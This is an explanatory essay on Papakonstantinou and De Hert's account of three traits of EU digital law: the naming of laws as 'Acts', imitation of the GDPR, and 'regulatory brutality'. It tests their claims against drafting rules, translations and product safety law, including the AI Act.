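# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality in EU digital law

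## The authors, their texts and the EU laws they describe

Two law professors, Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, see three patterns in the digital laws of the European Union (EU), which they call act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality. Act-ification is the EU's practice, since about 2019, of giving these laws official short titles with the word "Act" in them, such as "Digital Services Act". The two authors welcome this because people remember names better than numbers. GDPR mimesis is the EU's imitation, in many of these laws, of the vocabulary, rules and enforcement bodies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016 law on personal data. They think this is "ultimately a bad thing". Regulatory brutality is the EU's practice of imposing new terms, procedures and authorities on national legal systems with little regard for how well they fit. The authors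 accept this as a "necessary evil" as long as it does not break the basics of any country's legal order.

One could accept any of these claims and reject the others. Papakonstantinou and De Hert discuss them separately for most of *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, the 2022 journal article in which they develop all three. Only at the end do they offer a common explanation, the confidence of EU law-makers. On this view, EU law-makers used to follow the member states and harmonise rules that national parliaments had already written, but in digital technology they now legislate first.

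### Who wrote what, and when

Routledge, which published the authors' later book, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, lists Papakonstantinou as Professor of Personal Data Protection Law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), working on cybersecurity, intellectual property and technology regulation. De Hert is a professor in the same faculty and an associate professor at Tilburg University, and directs the VUB's research group on human rights. Papakonstantinou's specialism may partly explain why they use the GDPR as their standard of comparison.

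The argument came out in instalments. On 26 January 2021, Papakonstantinou alone published a post on the European Law Blog about the new trend in naming laws, and called the move "long-overdue" in the subtitle. The European Commission, the EU executive that drafts its laws, had recently proposed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. LSTS, the VUB's research group on law, science, technology and society, announced the post as a response to these proposals.

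De Hert joined for *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, which the same blog carried on 1 April 2021. The Commission had not yet released its draft law on artificial intelligence, so the two authors worked from a European Parliament resolution on the subject and left open whether the Commission would follow it. Their second joint post, on 8 July 2021, came after the draft AI Act had appeared that spring, and it added regulatory brutality to the list. (Anyone who looks these posts up from the article's footnote will find 4 January and 7 August instead. Day and month have changed places.)

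The order matters because the authors write in the article that the draft AI Act "essentially vindicated" all three of their observations. That seems fair for the names and the imitation of the GDPR, since the posts on both predate the draft. It's less fair for brutality, because they introduced the term only after the draft was out, and the draft may have helped inspire the idea. The Data Act is a better test because the Commission proposed it in February 2022, when all three posts were already public.

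The journal *Technology and Regulation* received the manuscript on 12 January 2022, before the Data Act proposal existed, so the authors must have added that law during revision. The article was published on 21 May 2022 (pages 48 to 60). It is more careful than the posts. In April 2021, for instance, the authors saw "not a trace" of the data protection scheme in the draft Digital Services Act, but a year later they saw part of the scheme there.

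Routledge published the book in hardback on 19 March 2024 and in paperback on 28 November 2025. It has the same main title as the article, which makes the two easy to confuse in citations. After an introduction come four parts, and the first three follow the article's plan closely:

- Part 1, on act-ification, has a chapter on popular names for EU laws, one on the titles of EU legal acts and one headed "Is act-ification useful?"
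- Part 2, on GDPR mimesis, opens with the article's own question, whether the GDPR's success has "dulled the EU legislator's imagination". Chapters on the EU data protection model and on the usefulness of imitating it follow.
- Part 3, on brutality, runs from the phenomenon itself through the basic principles of EU law to a chapter on why brutality is a problem.
- Part 4, "A new paradigm for EU law", covers the current reality of digital technologies in Europe and "The European way for the digital age". It takes up thirty pages, where the article has a conclusion of about one.

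Some of the wording has become stronger since the article, where the three traits are common to "all, or most" of the new digital laws. In its description of *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2024), Routledge calls them "common to all", although the heading of Part 2 still has a question mark after "all". The chapter title about brutality as a problem also sounds harsher than "necessary evil". This is weak evidence that the authors changed their minds, though, and their reasoning is still easiest to check in the article.

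### What the authors concede

Papakonstantinou and De Hert begin the article by limiting "digital technologies" to information technologies and choosing which laws to examine. They choose the AI Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and, for cybersecurity, either the Cybersecurity Act or the NIS Directive, "as appropriate each time". They caution that this choice, which affects how much the rest of the article can prove, is "highly selective, if not arbitrary", and perhaps self-serving too.

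Papakonstantinou and De Hert illustrate act-ification with the Cybersecurity Act, which has "Act" in its title, but illustrate regulatory brutality with the NIS Directive, which doesn't. So they never test a single cybersecurity law against all three claims. The article contains good evidence that the traits exist in some prominent laws, but rather little about how common they are across EU digital law. Finding that out would require looking at laws the authors did not pick.

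Papakonstantinou and De Hert admit that each of the three traits belongs to a field of law with its own large literature (the naming of EU legislation, data protection, and the relation between EU and national law). They say they give only as much of that background as their argument needs, and they accept a loss of "academic comprehensiveness" so that they can treat all three together.

The last caution concerns the names, which the authors ask readers not to take literally. They coined the names for blog posts and kept them because readers grasp them almost at once. "Mimesis", a Greek word long used in philosophy and art theory, here means only imitation. "Brutality" refers to a mindset that treats legal rules as tools for reaching policy goals, an idea the authors take from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. The word is not meant as an accusation of cruelty, but it is hard to hear as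 neutral, so it helps to replace it now and then with something duller, such as "poor fit with national law", and see whether the sentence still convinces.

### Regulations and directives

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between EU regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, much as a national statute would. A directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own legislation, so people and companies deal with the French, Greek or Polish law that carries it out. Both usually follow the same procedure, in which the Commission makes a proposal and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt it.

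The EU has governed data protection first by directive and then by regulation. Under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, Europeans knew the subject through their national data protection acts, and few outside the profession had reason to cite the directive. Europeans now cite the GDPR itself. Papakonstantinou and De Hert note, however, that every member state has also passed its own law to accompany the regulation.

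The EU used to write its digital rules mostly as directives: on personal data in 1995, databases in 1996, electronic commerce in 2000, privacy in electronic communications in 2002 and cybersecurity in 2016. Since the GDPR it has preferred regulations. The authors attribute this to harmonisation, since national versions of a directive tend to diverge and a regulation leaves much less room for that.

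Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe a real trend but slightly overstate how uniform it is. They write that the EU has been amending its directives through regulations in all of these fields except databases. But the Commission proposed to replace the NIS Directive with another directive, NIS 2, which they mention as an exception elsewhere in the article. The regulation on electronic privacy was also still a draft when they wrote.

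### The GDPR and its ancestors

The GDPR is built around a set of roles. A controller decides how personal data are used, a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a data subject is the person the data are about. If a shop keeps a list of its customers' addresses in a database hosted by another firm, the shop is a controller, the hosting firm is a processor, and the customers are data subjects. Nearly anything the shop or the hosting firm does with the list, even storing it, counts as "processing".

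The GDPR's principles require all processing to be fair and lawful, to serve a specified purpose, and to involve no more data than that purpose requires. Data subjects have rights against the controller to know what happens to their data, to see it, and to have mistakes corrected. The regulation also contains more technical instruments, among them impact assessments for risky projects, a duty to report data breaches, and controls on sending data outside the EU.

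Every member state must have an independent data protection authority, which enforces the rules, hears complaints and can impose fines. The national authorities cooperate through the European Data Protection Board, which can also make legally binding decisions.

Most of the GDPR's scheme is much older than 2016. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970. Sweden, France and Germany followed later that decade, and most other member states did so in the 1980s. These laws all had roughly the same scheme of special terms, principles, rights and a public agency. By the time of the 1995 Directive, only Italy and Greece had no such law. In their April 2021 post, the authors treat that directive as a merger of existing national approaches, with one new element, a working party for cooperation at EU level that has since become the European Data Protection Board. The GDPR then adapted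 the scheme to the internet and made additions such as a right to move one's data between services.

Other scholars give a similar account. In *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a group from Berkeley, Tilburg, Nijmegen and Amsterdam describe the GDPR as "an extension and refinement" of what the 1995 Directive already required. Müller and Kettemann (2024), in *European Approaches to the Regulation of Digital Technologies*, see the GDPR's adoption as a starting point for the digital laws that followed.

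Both descriptions can be true, but together they make imitation harder to prove. If a newer law resembles the GDPR, its drafters may have copied the GDPR, or they may have used the same older European regulatory techniques as the GDPR's drafters. Papakonstantinou and De Hert recognise part of this difficulty. They say that the GDPR "merely embodies" the EU's data protection system, and they require resemblance in all three of terms, rules and institutions before they call it mimesis.

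### The other laws, and the problem of drafts

The remaining laws in the authors' sample need a sentence each. The years are those of adoption.

- The NIS Directive (2016), on the security of network and information systems, obliged every member state to adopt a cybersecurity strategy, set up a competent authority and incident response teams, and make certain essential and digital services report incidents.
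- The Cybersecurity Act (2019) deals with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and with the certification of information technology.
- The Data Governance Act (2022) is meant to make data sharing more trustworthy, with a notification system for companies that act as go-betweens and a voluntary register for "data altruism" organisations, which collect data for the common good.
- The Digital Services Act (2022) covers the removal of illegal content, the transparency of advertising and recommender systems, and, as AI4Media's *The Digital Services Act Package* explains, additional duties for very large platforms to prevent abuse of their systems.
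- The Digital Markets Act (2022) is a list of do's and don'ts for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on, and Clifford Chance's *EU Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act* (2021) gives its rationale as rules up front in place of antitrust cases that take too long.
- The Data Act (2023) sets rules on fair access to data and their use, including rights for people and companies to the data that their connected products generate.
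- The AI Act (2024) applies different rules to AI systems at different levels of risk, an approach that Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), thought sensible in principle, though they had serious doubts about the draft's enforcement regime.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert worked from Commission proposals for five of these seven laws, all except the NIS Directive and the Cybersecurity Act. Parliament and the Council amended all five before adopting them. Article numbers and some of the vocabulary changed (the "user" of the draft AI Act became a "deployer"), so a parallel the authors drew in 2022 may be stronger, weaker or absent in the law that now applies. Their evidence is best on what the Commission wanted, and readers need the adopted texts to see what the EU enacted.

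On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council adopted them on 29 June 2026 and they entered into force in late July. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the changes include a clear timetable for the rules on high-risk systems.

A companion proposal on data goes further: it would repeal the Data Governance Act and, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, move its subject matter into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 29 May, shows that governments were still negotiating at that point. Papakonstantinou and De Hert found the mirroring of the GDPR "unmissable" in the Data Governance Act, so under the proposal one of their best examples would no longer exist as a separate law.

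## Act-ification: why EU digital laws are called Acts

Papakonstantinou and De Hert count an EU law as officially named only if its full title includes a name in brackets. The 35-word title of the Digital Markets Act, for example, gives the type of law, its number, the institutions that adopted it, the date, the subject and two directives that it amends, and ends with the name in brackets. Because of this test, they had to withdraw two examples from their own blogging, a regulation on cross-border health threats and a directive on the resilience of critical entities, which have short, plain titles without a name in brackets.

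The NIS Directive fails the test too, because its title doesn't include the name that the Commission and practitioners all use. The Commission could have corrected this in its 2020 proposal for a successor, but it left the name out again. Parliament and Council added it when they adopted that law in December 2022, after Papakonstantinou and De Hert had written their paper, so "NIS 2 Directive" is now an official name.

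Papakonstantinou and De Hert infer from such cases that EU law-makers name regulations but not directives. Their best evidence is from 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR and the directive on data protection in law enforcement on the same day and gave only the GDPR a name, in brackets. They wonder whether law-makers regard only regulations as real laws, since only regulations bind people directly. The pattern is a tendency at most, because the directives on electronic commerce (2000) and on privacy in electronic communications (2002) have official names, and so did the Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

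### The drafting rules

The EU's own drafting advice, the *Joint Practical Guide* of the Parliament, Council and Commission, discourages this practice. Guideline 8 allows a short title "where appropriate", but the commentary on it is much more restrictive. According to point 8.4, EU laws are already identified by number, short titles put accuracy and coherence at risk, and drafters should use them only where they significantly help the reader. Point 8.5 advises against adding a short title to the title of a new law, because it makes the title more cumbersome and leaves unclear whether the short title should be used afterwards. Drafters of a later law can instead define a short name for the earlier one in their own text, as they would any abbreviation.

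Every Act departs from point 8.5 of the Guide, which advises against putting a short title in the full title. Papakonstantinou and De Hert are too harsh in calling this rule a sweeping condemnation without any justification, since the Guide does give brief reasons, but they answer those reasons well. Americans both number and name their federal laws. Three more words will make little difference to a title that already lists the adopting institutions and every amended law. And the Guide's own example of a short title, the "Single CMO Regulation" on agricultural markets, appears in that regulation's full title, contrary to point 8.5.

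If they are right, the Guide should change rather than the practice. It had not changed by October 2023. On the wording of titles, the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint Handbook* (2023) still refers drafters to point 8 of the Guide and adds nothing about short titles. The Handbook doesn't bind the politicians who pass the laws, which may help explain why practice can differ from the rule.

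The names also depart from Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists the EU's legal instruments as regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions, but not "acts". This doesn't make the Digital Markets Act unlawful, since it is still a regulation and its title begins with that word. Papakonstantinou and De Hert point out that Article 289 uses the term "legislative acts", and they take this as a reason to prefer "act" to "law". But "legislative act" is a generic term that covers directives and decisions too, so "act" doesn't have the same meaning there as in "Digital Markets Act".

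### What a name is for

Papakonstantinou and De Hert first argue that names make laws easier to remember. Specialists can work with "Regulation 2016/679", but hardly anyone else can, and people can't rely on a law unless they know that it exists and have something to call it. They don't mind what drafters call a technical law that concerns a closed circle of companies, but they care about the names of laws that affect most people's lives. They draw on the scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini, who found that public involvement has become a dominant theme in the EU institutions, but that the institutions mostly conduct it in highly specialised language.

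The move from directives to regulations increases the need for memorable names, because people now have to look up and cite the EU law itself. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect that once all the new regulations are in force, there will be a "new European public space" for digital technology, centred on EU law instead of national law, and that people will need such names to take part in it. They think "Act" works well because it "denotes a law to any European" and people don't have to ask what a regulation or a directive is.

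Papakonstantinou and De Hert's only survey evidence is a 2019 Eurobarometer poll in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR, a high share for an EU law. But the GDPR is called a Regulation, the word they are glad to avoid, not an Act, and people learnt its name anyway. The poll is therefore some evidence that having a name helps a law become known, but not that calling it an Act does. Even the evidence for names in general is weak, because there is no comparison with an equally important law that lacks one, and people also came across the GDPR in consent requests and in news of fines.

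Parliament's own experiment with memorable names is a reason for caution. *Act*, Heinemann's 2022 essay on EU short titles, describes how Parliament in 2014 took up the idea of copying the American custom of naming laws after their sponsors, as in the Dodd-Frank Act. The first result, in March 2015, was the "Leichtfried-Lupi Directive", on the weights and dimensions of commercial vehicles. Parliament used such names in six files, none later than 2016.

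### The word the EU gave up

None of this explains why the EU chose "Act" over the plainer "Law". In 1957 the founders chose "regulation" and, according to a reading that Heinemann quotes, they did so to avoid terms that suggest a sovereign state. The Constitutional Treaty, signed in 2004, would have renamed regulations "European laws" and directives "European framework laws". French and Dutch voters rejected the treaty in 2005, and two years later the heads of government agreed that its replacement, which became the Treaty of Lisbon, would not use either term.

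Křepelka (2022), in *Several Acts and One Law as an Impulse for Reviving European (Framework) Laws*, agrees with Papakonstantinou that short names make EU rules more familiar to the public, but he also wants the treaty's vocabulary back. In many countries a "regulation" is something the executive issues. The word suited the EU when the Commission and national ministers made its rules. Now an elected Parliament adopts the main ones jointly with the Council, and he thinks people should be able to recognise them as statutes.

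He also argues that directives have become so detailed that they read like regulations, and he counts at least three dozen sets of rules that the EU has moved from one form to the other. The names "law" and "framework law" would show how close the two now are. He expects objections, for instance that the European Parliament has limited legitimacy, or that rules the EU amends so often don't deserve to be called laws. From his position, act-ification looks like a half-measure because it gives a few regulations the name of a statute but leaves the category unchanged.

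Křepelka calls the EU's choice of which laws to name random, while Papakonstantinou and De Hert call it conscious and persistent. Heinemann's reconstruction of how the Animal Health Law of 2016 got its name supports Křepelka, at least for the early days. The Commission's 2013 proposal had no short title and didn't need one, because it was simply a regulation "on Animal Health". Parliament and Council then disagreed about the wording of the title. On 28 April 2015 Latvia, which held the Council presidency, offered a compromise with "Animal Health Law" in brackets, a phrase Commission officials had used in their planning papers since 2008. The word "law", which the heads of government had ruled out in 2007, thus returned through a compromise on a different issue.

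The Acts look more deliberate, though perhaps only on the part of one department. Heinemann traces them to DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, which drafted the Data Governance Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and the Data Act, and probably modelled the names on its own Cybersecurity Act, proposed in 2017. The climate department meanwhile wrote a "European Climate Law". Heinemann offers this explanation tentatively and mentions another, that "law" can mean a whole body of rules and "act" only a single statute. The Data Governance Act is the best evidence that the department uses "Act" out of habit. Its plain title, "on European data governance", is hardly longer than the short one, so the short title can't help the reader much, and Heinemann suspects that the department just wanted it to match the others.

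### The Digital Markets Act in German, French and Czech

"Act" can denote a law to any European only if translations keep the word, and often they don't. The table compares the Commission's draft titles for the Digital Markets Act, which Heinemann collected, with the adopted titles, which come from Svobodová's *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union* (2024).

| Language | Draft (2020) | Adopted law (2022) | Main word as adopted |
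|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gesetz über digitale Märkte | Gesetz über digitale Märkte | statute |
| French | législation sur les marchés numériques | règlement sur les marchés numériques | regulation |
| Czech | akt o digitálních trzích | nařízení o digitálních trzích | regulation |

The German version uses the word for a statute passed by parliament. The French and Czech versions use the word for a regulation, which in both countries usually means an executive measure under a statute. Slovak is very close to Czech, but the Slovak version kept "akt", a neutral term for a legal act. The word for a statute in both languages is "zákon", which Svobodová finds in none of the Czech or Slovak short titles.

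Other Acts show the same split. In Heinemann's tables, nine of the 23 non-English versions of the Cybersecurity Act have the word for "regulation" in the short title, as do ten of the 23 for the Data Governance Act. The lawyer-linguists, who check that the language versions of a law agree, have a working group across the EU institutions. Heinemann learnt from an email in April 2022 that the group does not favour "act", because some official languages have no good equivalent, and would put "regulation" or "directive" in any short title.

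So the claim about "any European" is false, though a weaker version might be true. Křepelka notes that English was the source language for more than 90% of the pages the EU translated in 2021. English abbreviations also spread by themselves. Czechs say "GDPR", although Germans and Poles have their own abbreviations. If people pick up "AI Act" from the news in English, the official Czech title may not matter much. But that wouldn't support Papakonstantinou and De Hert's defence of the official short title, because the title wouldn't be what makes the law memorable.

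Svobodová grants that the names are practical and easy to remember, but complains that readers can't tell from "Act" or "Law" what kind of law they are reading. This did little harm while all these laws were regulations, but in 2023 the Commission proposed a Soil Monitoring Law that is a directive. Anyone relying on a directive must normally look for the national law that implements it. Papakonstantinou and De Hert count it as a benefit that people needn't learn the difference between regulations and directives, but this helps someone who wants to use a law much less than someone who only wants to talk about it. The lawyer-linguists' preference seems sensible, since a name like "General Data Protection Regulation" is memorable and also gives the legal form.

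### Beyond technology

Papakonstantinou and De Hert thought in 2022 that act-ification "seems like a technology-only phenomenon", though they didn't claim to know every field. In finance, consumer protection and energy, they found recent laws that the EU could easily have named but didn't. One on pan-European pensions has only the initials "PEPP" in brackets in its title. Křepelka likewise found Acts only in information technology. All three knew of the European Climate Law of 2021, which has an official name and isn't about digital technology. Because it isn't called an Act, their claim could still be defended, but only for the word "Act".

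By January 2024, even the title "Act" no longer reliably marked a law as digital. Svobodová lists eleven Acts, adopted or proposed, and three Laws (on animal health, climate and soil). Eight of the Acts are plainly digital: those on cybersecurity, data governance, digital markets, digital services, AI, data, interoperable public services and gigabit networks. The Chips Act, on the semiconductor industry, is a borderline case. The European Media Freedom Act and the Net-Zero Industry Act, on the manufacture of clean technology, fall outside digital law. Svobodová remarks that the EU seemed to keep "Law" for the environment, and that on this pattern the Net-Zero Industry Act should have been a Law.

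The bracketed short title is also sometimes added or removed between proposal and adoption. The Commission's 2022 proposal on the security of connected products had none, although it was commonly called the Cyber Resilience Act, and the law that Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 has one. The Net-Zero Industry Act lost its bracketed title on adoption, also in 2024, so it no longer counts as an Act under Papakonstantinou and De Hert's strict test.

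The habit has kept spreading. In 2025 the Commission proposed laws that it calls the Critical Medicines Act, the EU Space Act and the European Biotech Act, and in 2026 it proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act. Only those with the name in their full titles would pass the test, but the Commission clearly no longer keeps the word for digital laws, so "technology-only" is a fair description only of the Acts of 2019 to early 2022. Heinemann's explanation now covers only the early names, since DG CONNECT doesn't draft laws on medicines.

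### Citizens or standing

Svobodová thinks the EU's main aim is to set global standards, which fits this spread better. The names resemble those of American statutes, and many of the laws bind companies outside Europe. The Digital Markets Act, for example, applies to gatekeepers wherever they are established. In 2019, as candidate for Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen wanted Europe to lead the way to "a healthy planet and a new digital world", and most of the named laws belong to one of those two programmes. On this account, federalisation, the shift of law-making from national parliaments to the EU, is a side effect.

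Her explanation is plausible, but she infers the motive from the content of the laws and the politics around them. As she says, the Interoperable Europe Act concerns only public bodies within the EU. The Cybersecurity Act is older than von der Leyen's Commission. The GDPR also binds foreign companies, but it isn't called an Act.

The citizens' explanation has trouble with some of the same laws. Few people will ever want to invoke the Interoperable Europe Act, and the Climate Law puts its duties on EU bodies and member states. (Even there one can't be sure. Křepelka mentions a Prague court that in 2022 apparently treated the Climate Law as directly applicable in a case against four Czech ministries.)

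A name can serve both purposes, but the drafters' records could settle which one they had in mind. DG CONNECT's papers on the 2017 proposal, or other departments' comments on it, might show whether anyone discussed citizens or foreign governments. There is a real possibility that nobody discussed either. Křepelka looked at the preparatory documents of the Climate Law and found no sign of a debate about how to translate its name.

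Differences in translation make it possible to test whether the word "Act" helps citizens. The Digital Services Act, which affects almost everyone who uses a large platform, is a "nařízení" (regulation) in Czech and an "akt" in Slovak. A survey could ask people in both countries whether they have heard of it and whether they think it gives them any rights, with the GDPR, a "regulation" in both languages, as the baseline. If Slovaks did no better than Czechs, there would be little reason to think the word "Act" helps citizens. Testing whether it helps to give a law any name would require a different comparison, with a law such as the 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement, which has no official name.

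## GDPR mimesis: which EU digital laws copy the GDPR

Papakonstantinou and De Hert compare a law's terms, rules and enforcement bodies with those of the GDPR, and they find GDPR mimesis "only if all three conditions are met".

A law shows definitional mimesis if it has its own set of roles, arranged like the GDPR's. In the GDPR, a decision-maker (the controller) affects passive recipients (the data subjects), directly or through intermediaries (the processors), by carrying out one specially defined activity (processing personal data). Substantive mimesis requires general principles and specific rules like the GDPR's, and institutional mimesis requires a new system of authorities to enforce them. Papakonstantinou and De Hert require all three because many unrelated EU laws define special terms or set up a new agency.

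The test only works if the GDPR's scheme is distinctive. To show that it is, Papakonstantinou and De Hert rely on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who found that the GDPR doesn't fit the binary categories often used to classify regulation. This finding doesn't quite show that the scheme is distinctive, because a law can be hard to classify if it mixes familiar techniques, and Yeung and Bygrave say that the GDPR draws on a range of them. A mixture like that will have something in common with many other laws.

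### The laws that pass

The Data Governance Act is Papakonstantinou and De Hert's clearest case. They match its "data holders" with controllers, its "data users" with data subjects and "data sharing" with processing. They also find GDPR counterparts for its principles for data-sharing services, its controls on sending data outside the EU and its duty to keep an internal register. National authorities supervise the system and cooperate through a European Data Innovation Board.

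Some of these parallels are better than others. The draft required providers of data-sharing services to notify an authority, as companies had to under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but the GDPR abolished that system. *EU Digital Laws*, a guide from the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, agrees that the adopted rules on transfers abroad resemble the GDPR's. Miadzvetskaya (2023), in *Data Governance Act*, compared the two sets of transfer rules and concluded that the resemblance "should not be overstated". Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own April 2021 post on the European Law Blog calls the Innovation Board "no more than an expert body", unlike the GDPR's board, which has binding powers.

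Copying from the GDPR is still plausible, because the Commission invented new roles for the Data Governance Act when it could have reused those in the closely related 2019 Open Data Directive.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert also count the Data Act as a case of GDPR mimesis. Data holders again correspond to controllers, "data recipients" to processors, and users' rights to those of data subjects. Each member state must designate an authority, and the Innovation Board assists. They grant that some similarity was perhaps inevitable, since the Act covers both personal and non-personal data.

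Papakonstantinou and De Hert compare the "provider" of an AI system in the draft AI Act to the GDPR's controller. They treat importers, distributors and authorised representatives as intermediaries, and "users" as passive recipients. They also see similarities to the GDPR in the draft's exemption for private use, certification, register of AI systems, EU representatives for foreign companies and, perhaps most importantly, accountability. They find a further parallel in its national supervisory authorities and European AI Board. They concede that the draft differs notably from the GDPR in giving users no rights.

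### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

Papakonstantinou and De Hert never counted these two laws as full imitations of the GDPR, though the article can easily give that impression. In April 2021 they presented the pair as a counterexample to GDPR mimesis. A year later they still found no definitional or substantive mimesis in either law, but they thought the Digital Services Act's enforcement system "fully qualifies" as institutional mimesis. It has a Digital Services Coordinator in each country, a European board, and something close to the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which a company active in several countries deals mainly with one national authority.

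Both judgments concern the same Commission drafts of December 2020, so the change is in Papakonstantinou and De Hert's reading. The new reading seems right for the Digital Services Act. They also apply it to the Digital Markets Act, but without naming any institution in that law, and it's hard to see which one they could have named, because the Commission itself enforces the Act.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert call this "partial" mimesis, but their own rule excludes partial resemblances. They apply the rule more strictly to resemblances that don't involve the GDPR. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that the draft AI Act's approach to manipulative systems closely resembled EU consumer law, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert set this aside in a footnote because the resemblance was only partial. A resemblance to the GDPR should have to meet the same standard.

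Papakonstantinou and De Hert use path dependency to explain how far the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act copy the GDPR. Both laws, especially the Digital Services Act, build on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. That directive supplied aims and concepts but no enforcement mechanism, so the drafters needed a model only for enforcement. Elsewhere, the authors think, drafters turn to the GDPR when they mainly want to protect individuals from technology. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, and Yeung and Bygrave describe its orientation as "primarily preventative".

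A protective aim doesn't distinguish very well between the laws that copy the GDPR and those that don't. Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that the Digital Services Act is meant to protect consumers, while the Data Governance Act is meant to make more data available for use. They point out that only three of the draft AI Act's 85 articles support innovation. But Article 1 of the adopted version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Path dependency is the better explanation, but it poses a problem for their argument because the AI Act has its own model in product safety law.

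### Doubtful matches

The test seems strict, but a lot depends on what counts as a match. Its definitional part is too easy to pass if the same term can match either of two opposite roles in the GDPR. In the April 2021 post on the European Law Blog, the Data Governance Act's data holders correspond to data subjects and its data users to controllers. In the article, data holders correspond to controllers and data users to data subjects, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert don't mention the switch. The draft act gave the post's version some support, because a data subject could be a data holder, but under the adopted act nobody is the holder of data about themselves. The article's version is also doubtful, because a data user is a person or company with the right to use data for its own purposes, which is hardly a passive role.

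Data recipients under the Data Act are a poor match for processors too because, unlike processors, they get data for their own business. An example is a repair shop that needs the readings from a customer's machine.

The clearest mistake concerns the "users" in the draft AI Act, who were organisations or professionals, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with AI. The passive party was the applicant, for whom the draft defined no role. The draft's definition of a user excluded people who used AI systems in their private lives, an exemption that Papakonstantinou and De Hert list as a borrowing from the GDPR. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, quote the adopted definition of a "deployer", which still leaves out private use.

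Trying the test on a law that nobody suspects of copying the GDPR can show how much the test can prove. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) is one such law, and it concerns market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on toys, machinery and other goods. Under its definitions, a manufacturer places products on the market and reaches end users directly or through importers and distributors. For many products, a business in the EU must keep documents ready for inspection and tell the authorities about risks, much as controllers report data breaches. Every member state has at least one surveillance authority, and an EU network coordinates them.

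This regulation passes all three parts of the test if it is read as generously as Papakonstantinou and De Hert read the draft AI Act. But its framework dates from 2008, eight years before the GDPR. The combination they treat as distinctive of the GDPR also exists in at least one other large field of EU law.

### The AI Act as product safety law

Kaminski and Selbst describe the core of the AI Act as product safety law, built on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this system, a product must meet essential requirements before anyone may sell it. The provider shows that it does in a conformity assessment, adds the CE marking and can then sell it throughout the EU, where market surveillance authorities keep checking it. The AI Act applies the same procedure to high-risk AI systems.

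Kaminski and Selbst cite Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2021 analysis and a 2025 article by Nicolas Petit and Marco Almada, whose title places the Act between "the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights". On this reading, product law can explain the Act's roles without reference to the GDPR. Importers, distributors and authorised representatives are standard roles in product law, and the Act's provider is the equivalent of the manufacturer. Declarations of conformity, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert list among the similarities to the GDPR, are also standard in product law.

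Papakonstantinou and De Hert anticipate this objection in footnote 81. They accept that the draft externally resembled the New Legislative Framework, as the Commission itself had said. But they reply that product law doesn't burden companies with the principle of accountability or oblige authorities to be "impartial and objective", and that its Union Product Compliance Network doesn't resemble the European AI Board in any way.

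Papakonstantinou and De Hert are wrong about impartiality. Article 11(2) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation requires authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 70 of the adopted AI Act uses the same phrase (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 70*), so Parliament and the Council probably took it from product law.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert are right that the word "accountability" comes from the GDPR, but the duty they cite in the draft AI Act does not. In the GDPR, accountability means that controllers must comply with the principles and be able to demonstrate it. Articles 23 and 26(5) of the draft AI Act, which they cite for accountability, instead follow Article 4 of the market surveillance regulation, which covers a long list of product types. Under that article, a business in the EU must give authorities on request everything necessary "to demonstrate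 the conformity of the product". The draft AI Act puts the same duty on providers and importers in very similar words.

In both the EU Product Compliance Network and the AI Board, national officials coordinate their work but have no power to overrule one another's authorities. The European Data Protection Board does have that power, so on this point the AI Board is closer to the Network than to its supposed model. The two bodies differ in that the AI Board serves a single law, whereas the working group that revised the Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) consisted of national liaison offices and the chairs of groups for particular product sectors.

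### The AI Act as adopted

Parliament and Council then made parts of the Act more like the GDPR. Kaminski and Selbst find several ad hoc additions that don't fit the product safety framework, some made in response to feedback from groups that included data protection regulators.

Article 27 is one of the provisions that look most like the GDPR. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, much as controllers must assess risky uses of personal data. The two assessments overlap so much that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows deployers to refer to the GDPR assessment or reuse parts of it. (Article 27 won't apply before December 2027.)

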